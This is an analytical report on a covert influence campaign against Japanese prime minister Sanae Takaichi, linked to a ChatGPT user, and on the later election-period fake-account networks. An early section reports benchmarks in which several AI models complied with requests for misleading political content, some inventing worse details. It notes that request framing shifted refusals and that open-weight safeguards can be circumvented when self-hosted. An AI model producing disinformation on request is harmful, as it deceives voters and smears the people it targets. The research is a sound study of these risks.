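| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 62 | 96 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 76 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 78 | 97 | 97 |
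| Ministral 14B | France | 91 | 96 | 98 |

The most compliant models were the three small Ministral models from the French company Mistral, which all complied with around 90 per cent of the requests and often invented details that made the claims worse. Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, also complied more than the DeepSeek models, so an operator looking for a compliant model did not have to choose a Chinese one.

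DeepSeek and Kimi refuse many requests, but much of what they refuse is criticism of China. Those refusals would not have hindered a campaign against Takaichi. They might conceivably hinder police reports about dissidents, which have to mention the people and subjects that Chinese developers train their models to avoid.

OpenAI's own model complied with almost half of the researchers' requests, though it refused to help against Takaichi. The difference is probably that the researchers' prompts did not mention disinformation or say where a claim came from, while the user in the Takaichi case described the whole deception.

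Kanke (2026) found signs of the same thing in *DeflectBench*, which tested four models by asking for misleading replies to 80 claims, such as replies that attack the speaker or change the subject. GPT-5.5 refused 53 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 47 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.3 per cent, and Grok 4.3, an American model from Elon Musk's xAI, 0.1 per cent. When the user said they were running a political campaign and asked for a particular kind of misleading reply, GPT-5.5 refused every time and Claude 85 per cent of the time, while the other two still almost never refused. How a request was framed affected refusals far more than the claim it was about.

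Both studies used English prompts, and AI models graded the answers. Quelle and colleagues checked a sample of the grades against human judgements and found 92 per cent agreement, but Kanke did no such check. Quelle and colleagues think compliance is probably higher in other languages, which would include Japanese.

They also tested the models through an online service, which is not how the Chinese police teams supposedly ran theirs. Some of the refusals came from the service and would disappear without it. For example, Kimi's developer blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China with a filter outside the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that the safeguards of open-weight models in general "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they stand up to ordinary prompts. The published compliance rates are therefore closer to a minimum for someone who has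 the model's files and some technical skill.

### GoLaxy's documents

Another set of documents shows how hard it is to establish that an organisation with an AI model used it for a particular piece of work. These are internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by an institute of the state-controlled Chinese Academy of Sciences. They reached researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, apparently through an employee who was angry about pay and conditions. Goldstein and Benson have put them online in *The GoLaxy Documents*, whereas the ChatGPT user's reports are not public.

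GoLaxy promotes the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the company claims in documents that it can follow political debates, produce content and "perform rapid counterattacks". Before Taiwan's January 2024 election, GoLaxy recommended messages to exploit divisions in Taiwanese public opinion. The plan against Takaichi took much the same approach.

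The newspaper could not tell from the documents whether GoPro ever generated and spread propaganda automatically, or how well the company's campaigns worked. One campaign, which used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise for China's pandemic policy, seems to have made little difference. GoLaxy denied building a bot network and called the newspaper's information about it "misinformation". After the reporters contacted the company, it began removing references to its national security work from its website.

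The claim about DeepSeek grew as others retold it. The New York Times wrote that GoLaxy's public platform had begun using DeepSeek, citing the company's website. Goldstein and Benson's essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) also connected DeepSeek's R1 model with the public platform. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) then reported that GoLaxy had created fake personas using tools that included DeepSeek's reasoning model. That may be true, but most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before R1 existed, so they cannot be evidence for it.

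Experts also disagree about how much GoLaxy's technology changes propaganda. Benson said in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived, Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) that cost and human labour used to limit propaganda, and that the GoLaxy discovery "showed those limits no longer apply". Ohlberg thinks those limits remain. She says most Chinese systems still depend on human operators, fully autonomous ones are largely in testing, and GoLaxy itself was short of money and had trouble creating fake personas on Facebook. But she does expect AI to help with the shortage of staff who write foreign languages well.

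The ChatGPT user's reports support Ohlberg's view. An organisation with access to AI was still reporting 300 human operators in one province well after the dates on most of GoLaxy's papers. People unsurprisingly feature more in the police reports than in GoLaxy's documents, since the police were describing their work to superiors, while GoLaxy was partly promoting its technology. Nothing published connects GoLaxy to this user, although the company has reportedly worked for China's internal security agencies.

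### What a refusal achieves when there are substitutes

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) showed that small language models running on ordinary hardware can produce coherent political messages in the voice of an invented person. Olejnik concludes that restricting access to models is no longer a good defence, and that defenders should concentrate on detecting and disrupting campaigns. This is an argument against relying on refusals, and a refusal may even make detection harder if the user switches to a local model.

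This user's behaviour complicates that argument. According to their own reports, the police teams were already using local models for internal documents, the same job the user kept bringing to ChatGPT. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so using it there was probably inconvenient and risky. The user evidently thought it was worth it, perhaps because ChatGPT wrote better or perhaps only out of habit. But if local models had been a perfect substitute, the user would have had little reason to come back after the refusal.

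So the refusal may have deprived the user of advice from the model they seemed to prefer. It is hard to say how much that advice would have helped. The best open-weight models are not far behind. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. A six-month gap might matter for planning a complicated campaign, but hardly for writing an angry post about the price of rice.

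Better advice might not have saved the campaign. Its operators could evidently produce posts and pictures without ChatGPT, but they seem to have lacked accounts that lasted and had real followers. The platforms removed almost 200 accounts in a few days, which probably damaged the operation more than ChatGPT's refusal did. The operators also could not keep the results hidden on their own machines, because the posts had to appear on public sites to have any chance of working.

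## The hashtags and memes of October and November 2025, and how few people saw them

The "right-wing symbiont" hashtag from the status report was little used. OpenAI found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, and on a YouTube channel. A symbiont is an organism that lives in close association with another, so the phrase presumably meant that Takaichi and the far right depended on each other. The insult is awkward in English, and the first Japanese version was apparently awkward too, because the operators seem to have reworded it within a few weeks.

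### From 27 October to 19 November

The visible campaign had begun by 27 October, six days after Takaichi took office. That day a Pixiv account posted five cartoons, and it had added nothing else by the time OpenAI looked. Pixiv listed four of the cartoons as AI-generated. The site asks people to declare such images when they upload them and lets other users hide them, so if the operators applied the label themselves, they made the cartoons easier to avoid.

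Someone also created the YouTube channel on 27 October and uploaded a video of Takaichi with the English title "Right-wing Symbiotes". The English title was an odd choice for a campaign aimed at Japanese viewers. The same video went up again on 6 November with the Japanese hashtag, and a third time on 18 November with the reworded one. The Blogspot account also dated from October.

OpenAI does not explain why so much happened on 27 October. Donald Trump arrived in Tokyo that day for talks with Takaichi, so US tariffs were in the news, but the operators may just have been ready by then.

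In November, accounts on several sites began using the second hashtag, which means the same thing but is more idiomatic Japanese. They posted the same memes as before. OpenAI thinks the second hashtag was probably an update by the same operators, mainly because the YouTube channel used both for one video. If so, someone noticed the clumsy wording only after most of the known accounts had launched with it. But on 19 November, a day after the YouTube channel switched, an X account that had insulted Chinese dissidents in January used the original hashtag in five posts.

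The October memes that OpenAI describes concerned far-right ties and tariffs, both topics in the user's plan. The accusation of warmongering was added in November, after Takaichi suggested that Japan could respond militarily if China attacked Taiwan. An X account that had posted one of the memes criticised these remarks in English, and the posts of 19 November combined the new accusation with an earlier one. One called her "one of the most dangerous women in the world" and said she had threatened to start a war with China.

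The October memes did not mention China, but the November posts made Beijing's complaint in nearly the same terms Beijing used, which gave readers a much better clue to who might be behind them. The use of English also suggests that some of the posts were meant for people outside Japan, or that whoever wrote them paid little attention to the audience.

It is unclear how much of the rest of the plan appeared in public. In its newsletter, OpenAI wrote that the posts "sought to inflame domestic political debates around immigration and economic strain". But the detailed account of the case contains no example of a post about immigration or household costs. OpenAI may have seen such posts and left them out, or the newsletter may attribute to the posts themes that appeared only in the plan.

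### A forged meeting and a muddled cartoon about beef

One of the Blogspot memes claims that Takaichi "had a secret meeting with the representative of Issuikai". The operators faked the meme's picture by editing her into a photograph of Mitsuhiro Kimura, who leads the group. OpenAI traced the original photograph to the website Nippon.com.

Issuikai belongs to Japan's "new right", a nationalist current that grew out of the student movements of the 1960s and 1970s and drew many followers of the novelist Yukio Mishima. Unlike most of the Japanese right, it is hostile to the United States. In an interview with Despite Borders, *We are strongly opposing to a policy*, Kimura said the group wants to free Japan from its "subsidiary position" towards America. He has also cultivated contacts in Russia and its client territories. Fake Observers' *Mitsuhiro Kimura*, an entry on a website about biased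 election observers, lists visits to South Ossetia and Abkhazia in 2010 and to Crimea in 2014.

This makes Issuikai a poor choice for the smear. Takaichi supports the alliance with the United States, so readers who knew the group would have found the association odd, and others would have needed an explanation. The forgery was also unnecessary. An operator with a decent knowledge of Japanese politics could have used a real photograph, published by newspapers in 2014, of Takaichi posing beside the leader of a tiny Japanese neo-Nazi party. Her office said she had not known who he was.

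The other Blogspot meme, about beef, has a Chinese title that translates as "50% tariff shock! American beef has swallowed half of Japan's market", but the Japanese caption on the picture announces that Australia "seizes the opportunity and secures its position". The United States charges a tariff of 15 per cent on most Japanese goods, not 50 per cent, and a US tariff on Japanese exports would not make American beef cheaper in Japan. The texts that OpenAI translates do not mention Takaichi.

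Japanese readers can understand many Chinese characters, but they would have seen at once that the title was not Japanese. This was a worse mistake than the confusion over tariffs, because the campaign depended on passing as local opinion. Someone seems to have copied the title from a working document and forgotten to translate it.

OpenAI does not explain how it judged that its models probably did not produce the memes and the English comments, although in other cases it has matched posts to text its models produced. ChatGPT seems to have handled only paperwork in the Takaichi case, with people or other software making what the public saw. By contrast, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT both to edit work reports and to draw political cartoons against US tariffs.

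### How few people saw the posts

When OpenAI checked the YouTube channel on 28 November, none of the three uploads had more than four views, though the first had been online for a month. Some of those views may have come from the uploader or from investigators, so it is possible that no ordinary viewer watched the videos.

Posts on X and Pixiv typically had no engagement. OpenAI seems to mean likes, shares and replies, because it counts views separately. It publishes no view figures for X, so some users may have seen the posts there without reacting. OpenAI judges that many of the posts had so few views that they probably never reached a real audience. Posts on Pixiv got only slightly more views than those on YouTube, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108.

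That is about twice as many views as the least viewed of the Russian operation's six tweets received. The pro-Russian blogger Himuro averaged over 2,000 times as many views per post in Japanese.

The operation's accounts had little time to gain followers. Those that OpenAI found were created mainly around late October, and by the user's count the platforms removed almost 200 accounts within days. The hashtag did little to make up for this, because hashtags help people find posts when they search for them, and nobody in Japan had a reason to search for "right-wing symbiont". The operators could have attached their memes to a hashtag that people were already using. Inventing their own made it hard for the public to come across the posts, and it also helped investigators find them.

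The results were poor even by the low standards of the user's unit, where under 150 posts, or less than 0.3 per cent of the total on Western platforms, had received over 300 shares or comments. A post with 200 shares would not be counted among these but might still have had thousands of readers. The number of posts with no response at all would be more useful here, but the user does not seem to have recorded it.

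The 150 successes may also be less impressive than they look, because operators with thousands of accounts can share and comment on their own posts. OpenAI's *Sneer Review* describes an earlier operation from China in which two TikTok videos gathered 25,000 likes and tweets by the main account typically drew around 10,000 views each. Because the network had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments, OpenAI advised caution with all the engagement figures. The Takaichi figures are easier to trust because they are so low that the operators are unlikely to have inflated them much.

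### The Breakout Scale

View counts are hard to compare between sites, and a high count can come from people who already agreed with the message. In 2020, before he worked for OpenAI, Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale to deal with these problems. He explained it again in an essay for a collection that Jackson and Smith (2022) introduced, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. An operation's rating depends on how many platforms it uses and how many communities its content reaches. A community here means a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper.

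| Category | What has happened | Example from Nimmo's essay |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content is on one platform and stays in one community | Twitter bots that only retweet each other |
| Two | It is on several platforms without breaking out, or reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on over 300 sites, usually to no response |
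| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in a few countries shared its posts |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that included two tweets by Russian trolls |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Venezuela's foreign minister retweeting a Spamouflage video to 1.7 million followers |
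| Six | It has a direct effect on policy or events, or credibly threatens to | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by a covert Indian network |

Nimmo designed the scale to measure an operation's potential for impact while an investigation is still going on, not whether the operation changed anyone's mind. He reasons that an operation can only influence people who see it, so "not being seen by an audience is an indicator of failure", though being seen does not prove success.

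OpenAI rated the three other covert influence operations in its February 2026 publication on this scale, but not the Chinese one, and gave no reason. The Chinese case covers many campaigns against many targets, and Nimmo recommends rating a long-running operation one moment at a time, so a single rating for everything the user described would not have meant much.

Rated on their own, the posts against Takaichi are Category Two, because they appeared on at least four platforms and OpenAI found no evidence that a real community on any platform shared them. Nimmo gives the same rating to a very similar Spamouflage video from November 2020 about the American epidemic. The operators posted it on YouTube, on a Facebook page with no followers and on Twitter, where a cluster of accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures retweeted one another. He found that Spamouflage was usually at Category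 Two, with occasional jumps to Category Five.

Category Two makes the campaign sound more successful than it was. The Takaichi operators' rating is higher because they opened accounts on four sites, which takes little effort. A Facebook page with thousands of devoted followers would rank lower, at Category One, if its posts never spread beyond those followers. The scale also has no category for content that reaches no community at all.

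The other ratings in OpenAI's publication show that an operation's category is a poor guide to how many people saw it. The company puts an operation in Argentina, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader, at the low end of Category Four. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news outlets seem to have published some of its articles. A Russian operation in Africa got the same rating for the same reason. One tweet from the Rybar content farm drew over 150,000 views, but OpenAI puts Rybar only at the top of Category Three because it did not see mainstream outlets amplify the operation. Getting one article into a newspaper would have raised the Takaichi campaign's rating more than thousands of extra views on Pixiv.

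The campaign reached the news in February 2026, when OpenAI exposed it, and far more people must have read about the hashtag then than saw it the previous autumn. This does not make it a Category Four operation, because journalists reported it as a smear and named the suspected source. Nimmo worries about investigators giving an obscure operation the audience it failed to find, and suggests that it may be better to observe operations in the two lowest categories without exposing them until there is a confident attribution. OpenAI waited about three months after its last checks on the posts before publishing.

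### What the counts miss

The figures cover only the posts still online when OpenAI searched. OpenAI found the hashtags in a handful of places and noted that the platforms may already have deleted other posts. Any deleted posts could have reached more people than the surviving ones, since accounts that attract attention also attract complaints, but they would have had little time to do so if the platforms removed the accounts as quickly as the user reported.

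OpenAI names only two of the hashtags the user mentioned, "right-wing symbiont" and its later variant, and does not say whether it searched for the rest. A more naturally worded hashtag could have spread further, and would have been harder to trace because ordinary critics might have used it too.

Influencers are a bigger gap in OpenAI's search. If one of the Japanese influencers whom the operators supposedly approached had agreed to help, the post would have reached real followers in normal Japanese, probably without the strange hashtag, and the search would have missed it. Nimmo counts any influencer with a major following as a celebrity on the scale, so one such post could have moved the campaign from Category Two to Category Five. There is no evidence that this happened, and the writer would probably have reported such a success.

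The complaints from fake foreign residents, if anyone sent them, would not appear in the figures either. An email to a member of the Diet has no view count and needs only one reader. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations meant to go viral but works less well for those that do not need a wide audience. It cites a warning from Anthropic, which reported in April 2025 that a commercial service had used Claude to run fake personas for paying clients. Anthropic wanted new ways to evaluate operations built on "relationship building and community integration".

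This criticism applies to the emails and the influencers but not to the hashtag, because memes only work if people see them. The Breakout Scale would also still capture an email's success if a politician had repeated a forged complaint in public, which would have put the campaign in Category Five, or if the campaign had changed policy, which would have put it in Category Six. But the scale cannot capture the effect of a letter that quietly makes a politician a little more hostile to Takaichi, or to immigrants.

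Finding such an effect would require a different kind of research. *Decoding disinformation impact*, in which the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab compares six ways to assess disinformation, separates potential impact from effective impact. Researchers can estimate potential impact from traces such as views and shares. Effective impact means changes in what people think or do, and proving it often takes studies of the people themselves. Such a study would be pointless for a video with four views, but in the case of the emails, someone could at least ask Diet members' offices whether they received any suspicious complaints about Takaichi and immigration in late October.

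"Engagement was limited. But that's not the point," wrote Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, in the company's newsletter. Baker thinks "institutional capacity", meaning the staff and accounts that the user described, is a better measure than engagement.

This is a reasonable way to judge what Chinese law enforcement might do next, but it is little help in understanding what happened to Takaichi. It also relies mostly on the user's figures, which are weaker evidence than a public view count. If those figures are right, an organisation with 300 operators in one province performed poorly. It put a Chinese title on a meme meant for Japanese readers, and its most-viewed cartoon got 108 views.

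A better reason to take a failed campaign seriously is that the next attempt may succeed. Secondary Infektion spent years posting forgeries that hardly anyone noticed. Then, before the 2019 British general election, it planted leaked documents about trade talks with the United States, and the opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presented them to the public during the campaign. Investigators could recognise the operation behind the leak because they had studied its methods when few others were paying attention.

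## Larger campaigns against Takaichi, November 2025 to February 2026

Much larger groups of accounts attacked Takaichi over the following three months. By then she had given Beijing a bigger grievance than her message about Inner Mongolia. In January she also called an election, which gave hostile operators a date to work towards.

### What Takaichi said about Taiwan

On 7 November 2025, Katsuya Okada, a member of the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party, questioned Takaichi in a Diet committee about when Japan may fight on behalf of another country. Japan's constitution renounces war, and for decades its governments held that the country could use force only if Japan itself was attacked. Legislation from 2015 added an exception for a "survival-threatening situation", in which an attack on a country with close ties to Japan puts Japan's survival at risk. Okada considered the definition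 vague and asked what it covered.

Takaichi replied that a government has to assume the worst. She said that China might try to take control of Taiwan by blockade, disinformation or force, and that the use of military force around Taiwan could amount to a survival-threatening situation. She also said that Japan wanted the Taiwan question settled peacefully through dialogue, and that it could not send troops to another country to defend it. Sinopsis' *China’s “Special Cognitive Warfare Operation” Against Japan and Its Trajectory*, which analyzes the Japanese transcript of the exchange, concludes that she meant supporting American forces, not sending a Japanese force to save Taiwan.

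The Chinese government called her answer a declaration that Japan would intervene, and demanded that she retract it. Sinopsis regards that description as a deliberate distortion. It was certainly an exaggeration, though ISPI also wrote that she had said Japan "would intervene". Her answer did raise the possibility of intervention, because a survival-threatening situation is by definition one in which Japan may use force. Takaichi was the first prime minister to say explicitly that a war over Taiwan might create one.

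### Beijing's open campaign

Xue Jian, the Chinese consul general in Osaka, responded with a threat, part of which Lee translates in *PRC Cognitive Warfare Targets Japan's Security Normalization* as "the dirty neck that sticks itself in must be cut off". China's Foreign Ministry criticised Takaichi on 10 November and summoned the Japanese ambassador a few days later.

China then took economic measures against Japan. By late December it had suspended imports of Japanese seafood, reduced flights to Japan and urged its citizens to travel there less, according to *China’s Disinformation Campaign and the Implications for Japan* (Soh, 2025). Chinese fighter jets had also allegedly aimed their radar at Japanese aircraft twice. On 6 January China banned exports to Japan of items with both civilian and military uses, and on 24 February, after the election, it blacklisted 40 Japanese firms. Lee thinks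 the economic damage was limited, because Japan has been finding other suppliers since China first used such pressure in 2010, and sees the measures as mainly psychological.

Chinese officials also criticised Takaichi abroad. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, wrote twice to the secretary-general and accused Takaichi of "a grave violation of international law". The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, published an editorial questioning Japan's sovereignty over Okinawa. *Normalising disinformation*, an article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the Chinese embassy in Australia posted four videos criticising Japan and Takaichi on 19 November.

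Soh calls this a disinformation campaign. Some of the claims were dubious, such as another Chinese diplomat's allegation that Japan was stockpiling more plutonium than civilian use requires. But China made the claims openly, so this was not a covert influence operation.

ASPI argues that China had been moving from covert networks to embassies and state media during 2025 because researchers and platforms kept exposing the fake accounts. Between January and October, it found about 780,100 references on X and in news coverage to China's official name for its war against Japan, compared with around 16,800 in 2024. The figures show that China was already promoting the memory of Japanese militarism before Takaichi took office, although the eightieth anniversary of the war's end would have produced an increase anyway. ASPI expected the covert networks to persist, and its research partner, the Japanese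 firm Japan Nexus Intelligence, reported a large one three months after Takaichi's remarks.

Yomiuri Shimbun, a large Japanese newspaper, found an account based in China that had posted about 15 misleading videos since November, according to Asia News Network's *Videos plagiarised, reposted with false subtitles claiming Japan's 'Ryukyu belongs to China'*. The videos were ordinary clips of Japanese people, with subtitles added to make them appear to say that Okinawa's island chain belongs to China. One clip was originally an advertisement for a facility in western Japan. The videos are hard to attribute, because an individual nationalist could have made them as easily as a government office.

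### Yomiuri and Sakana AI on the surge after six days

Yomiuri also worked with the Japanese company Sakana AI to find out when online criticism of Japan surged after the Taiwan remarks. They published the results on 23 March 2026.

Sakana AI (2026) describes a system in which three language models read posts and identify the argument behind each one. For example, the system interpreted a demand that Takaichi withdraw an erroneous statement as a complaint about interference in Taiwan, although the post did not contain the word "Taiwan". The company processed 1.1 million posts this way. The system then generated a very large number of hypotheses, with supporting data, for human analysts to examine.

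The published findings cover 400,000 posts critical of Japan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*, a Korean summary of Yomiuri's report. 320,000 were X posts in Japanese, English or Chinese, and the rest were from Weibo. The X posts dated from 24 October, two weeks before Takaichi's remarks, to 17 January.

Few posts criticised Takaichi in the first three days after she spoke. The number rose briefly on 10 November, when China's Foreign Ministry criticised her, and then sharply from 13 to 14 November, when China summoned Japan's ambassador. Posts from Weibo accounts affiliated with the Communist Party followed a similar pattern. Yomiuri concluded that Beijing had spent a "silent six days" watching Japan's reaction and choosing a strategy, and that the Chinese government had very probably then begun posting criticism on a large scale.

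The timing of the surge is better established than its cause. Summoning an ambassador makes news, so ordinary Chinese users, Japanese opponents of Takaichi and foreign commentators could all have posted more on those days without instructions from anyone. The Weibo data are somewhat stronger evidence of state direction, because party-affiliated accounts take instructions and China's censors could have suppressed the other posts. But neither Sakana AI nor The Asia Business Daily says how many of the 400,000 posts came from accounts with a known connection to the Chinese state.

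If a system generates enough hypotheses, some will also fit the data well by chance, so much depends on how Yomiuri checked the one it chose. Its reporters interviewed Japanese and Chinese officials, as well as experts. One Japanese official said that decision-making in China was "like a black box" but that the conclusion did not seem out of place. The official found the story plausible but had no direct knowledge of how China made its decisions. Sakana AI also has a commercial interest in impressive results, since it announced in the same post that defence and intelligence would be one of its two main areas of business.

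Sinopsis instead argues that Xi Jinping's leadership had prepared a campaign in advance and used Takaichi's answer as a pretext. That is not easy to reconcile with six days of hesitation, although a government might have had its arguments ready and still needed time to decide whether to use them. The ChatGPT case offers limited support for the idea of preparation. People connected to Chinese law enforcement were already posting against Takaichi when she answered Okada, so one part of the Chinese state did not need the Taiwan remarks as a reason to attack her. But their operation was tiny and had started over a different issue, so it does not show that the leadership had a plan.

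### New accounts for the February election

On 19 January 2026 Takaichi announced that she would dissolve the House of Representatives. She did so on 23 January, the official campaign began on 27 January, and Japan voted on 8 February.

The newspaper Nikkei examined X accounts that spread hashtags such as "Takaichi Sanae, traitor to the people" and "Takaichi Sanae must step down" after reports of an early election appeared in mid-January. It identified about 400 accounts as part of a Chinese information operation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election*. At least 76 per cent of them were created in December or later, and their posting in Japanese peaked around 19 January. By 4 February, four days before the vote, X had restricted or frozen more than 40 per cent of them.

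Many posts were about Takaichi and the Unification Church, a religious movement whose ties to the LDP became a scandal after former prime minister Shinzo Abe was assassinated in 2022. Abe's killer blamed the church for taking large donations from his mother. The church was a better subject than Issuikai, the small nationalist group in the October memes, because nearly every Japanese voter would have heard of the controversy.

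Nikkei's case for a Chinese origin is difficult to assess. The Asia Business Daily reports two features of the accounts, which revealed almost nothing about their owners and posted the same kind of content in coordination. Those are good reasons to think that the accounts were inauthentic, but a Japanese political group could run accounts like that too. The hashtags don't indicate the origin either, because calls for a prime minister to resign are common in any democracy.

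Japan Nexus Intelligence reported a larger group of about 3,000 accounts on X. According to The Asia Business Daily's *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election*, which summarises a Yomiuri story, they were all created between 19 and 24 January. About 1,000 wrote posts and the other 2,000 shared them. The accounts claimed, in Japanese and English, that Takaichi was buying votes from the Unification Church, that she had opened the way to a military build-up and that her policies would make young people pay more for social security.

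Each account posted very little. A representative of the firm suggested that the operators were trying to avoid X's spam controls, which can lock an account that posts a lot of similar material. If so, the tactic helped accounts last longer but prevented any of them from gaining a following.

The firm gave more specific reasons for suspecting China. The Japanese read like a translation, and some hashtags contained unnatural expressions or simplified characters, the forms used in mainland China. Some images came from Chinese blogs and state media. Together, this evidence is fairly persuasive, because it would be strange for a Japanese opponent of Takaichi to write bad Japanese with simplified characters in it, although someone outside China could have copied the images and, in principle, faked the language mistakes. The evidence points to Chinese-speaking operators more clearly than to the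 Chinese government, and Yomiuri wrote only of a "strong possibility" that the operation came from China.

Suspicious accounts had appeared in a Japanese election before Takaichi became party leader. A study of the July 2025 upper house election found signs of automated behaviour, such as mass reposting, in around 9,400 accounts, according to Asia News Network's *Certain claims spread rapidly on social media during Japan’s Upper House election* (2026). Counting accounts that behave like bots is therefore not enough to identify a campaign against her, or to link one to China.

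Adding the figures of 400 and 3,000 could count some accounts twice, because both groups posted on X about the same church in the same weeks. Outsiders can't check for overlap without the two lists of accounts.

### The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' network

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on China, published the only one of the four studies to cover several countries. FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) describes a network of more than 330 inauthentic accounts, active from December 2025 to February 2026 on X, Tumblr, Blogspot, Quora and YouTube. Reuters reported on the research at the same time and gave the figure as at least 327.

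Maria Riofrio, the researcher, divided the network into six clusters. The largest, with 151 accounts, targeted Americans and blamed Donald Trump for the fentanyl crisis. Others attacked Uyghur activists, the president of the Philippines, and American organisations that China accuses of meddling in Taiwan. The cluster on Takaichi had 35 X accounts and nine Tumblr channels, which presented her as a corrupt, "cult-backed" leader who was taking Japan to war.

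Riofrio found the accounts through overlapping hashtags and coordinated messages. She connected them to China partly because they repeated Beijing's positions on several unrelated issues and their methods resembled those of Spamouflage. X's location feature also showed that several accounts were based in Hong Kong or connected through the Chinese version of the Android app. This is probably the best evidence, because many of these accounts claimed to belong to citizens of the countries they wrote about. But "several" may be a small part of a network of over 300, and FDD does not say how many of them belonged to the Takaichi cluster.

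FDD also notes that the accounts were most active during office hours in China. This timing is useful evidence about the accounts that posed as Americans, because the Chinese working day falls in the American evening and night, but it is nearly useless for the accounts aimed at Japan, which is only one hour ahead of China.

The range of subjects is harder to explain innocently. A Japanese critic of Takaichi might post often about her links to a church, but would have little reason to coordinate with accounts defending China's record in Xinjiang. This argument depends on FDD having grouped the accounts correctly. If Riofrio included some genuine Japanese critics because they used the same hashtags, the other accounts in the network would make them seem linked to China too.

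Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Reuters that FDD's analysis was "groundless". Liu said that China opposes the use of fake accounts to manipulate public opinion, and accused the researchers of smearing others "based on speculation". In the remarks Reuters quotes, Liu does not address the evidence about locations or coordination. FDD's publication ends by calling for a permanent US government body to counter such operations, which gives FDD an interest in the findings and is a reason to check its evidence.

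The study also describes a possible solution to the October operation's failure to reach people. Accounts without followers can still find an audience if a site's algorithm recommends their posts. According to FDD, other fake accounts in the network posted thousands of replies and reposts to make the American posts look popular. Six accounts with fewer than ten followers each received hundreds of likes, reposts and replies and nearly 18,000 views for their posts about fentanyl by 12 February.

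The results for Takaichi were more modest. A post accusing her of belonging to a cult had two likes but more than 1,000 views, over nine times the views of the most popular October meme on Pixiv. Some of those views may have come from the network itself, and others may have come from people who scrolled past without reading the post.

### How the election accounts compare with the October operation

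The table leaves out Yomiuri and Sakana AI's study, which measured posts by anyone critical of Japan and did not identify a group of operators.

| | October operation | Nikkei | Japan Nexus Intelligence | FDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | A few found; almost 200 removed, according to the user | About 400 | About 3,000 | 35 on X and nine on Tumblr |
| Timing | Posts from 27 October to 19 November | At least 76% created from December; most active around 19 January | Created 19 to 24 January | Active around the February election |
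| Sites | X, Pixiv, Blogspot, YouTube | X | X | X and Tumblr |
| Main accusations | Far-right ties, US tariffs, later warmongering | Unification Church, treason | Unification Church, militarism, costs for the young | Corruption, cult backing, militarism |
| Use of AI | Four cartoons labelled as AI-generated | Videos | Images that appeared AI-generated | Not reported |
| Reach | At most 108 views on Pixiv | "Limited" | Not reported | One post with over 1,000 views |

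The operators of the election accounts better understood what Japanese people were arguing about, and they chose hashtags that a real protester might use. The complaint about social security resembles the cost-of-living part of the user's plan. The summaries of the later studies do not mention immigration, which was prominent in the plan.

Like the October posts, posts from the accounts that Japan Nexus Intelligence identified contained awkward Japanese. AI had evidently not fixed this problem, although modern models write good Japanese. The operators may have used poor translation tools or published the hashtags without having a Japanese speaker check them.

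No published evidence shows that the people who ran the October operation also ran any of the later ones. None of the studies reports an account, image or hashtag that also appears in OpenAI's description of the October posts. None of them connects the election material to ChatGPT or identifies the AI tools the operators used.

The strongest connection is that OpenAI linked the ChatGPT user's activity to Spamouflage, and Riofrio considers the network she described a likely part of it. But the name Spamouflage covers a great many accounts and does not identify a particular office. Google told Reuters that Spamouflage had become more assertive in the Asia-Pacific and had targeted Japan's leaders, which makes FDD's conclusion more believable but does not confirm it for these accounts. The ChatGPT user also claimed that other parts of China had teams like theirs, so two similar campaigns could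 come from different offices with the same target.

News reports tended to treat the campaigns as connected. The Washington Examiner's *China’s all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances* (2026) presented the ChatGPT case as part of "a concerted effort to destabilize Japan". Chinese agencies were hostile to Takaichi, and several may have received similar instructions after November, but nobody has published an order that connects the October request to the later campaigns.

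The relationship between the three groups of election accounts is uncertain. Reuters described Nikkei's accounts as a different set from FDD's, and FDD called its own network previously unreported. But all three groups used the same platform during the same period and made the same accusation about a religious movement. The researchers could settle much of this by comparing their lists of accounts and looking for identical images or creation times.

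### The landslide of 8 February

If the fake accounts were meant to remove Takaichi from office, they failed. Her LDP won 315 of the 465 seats in the House of Representatives, and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, won 36, giving the coalition 351. The LDP alone had more than two-thirds of the seats, which was unprecedented in post-war Japan (Bogusz, 2026, *The party needs an enemy*).

The campaigns could still have cost the LDP some votes, even though it won the election easily. Nobody knows how many seats it would have won without the hostile posts. Most members of the House represent single-member districts, where a party with a moderate lead in votes can win nearly all the seats in an area, so a small loss of support could barely change the number of seats.

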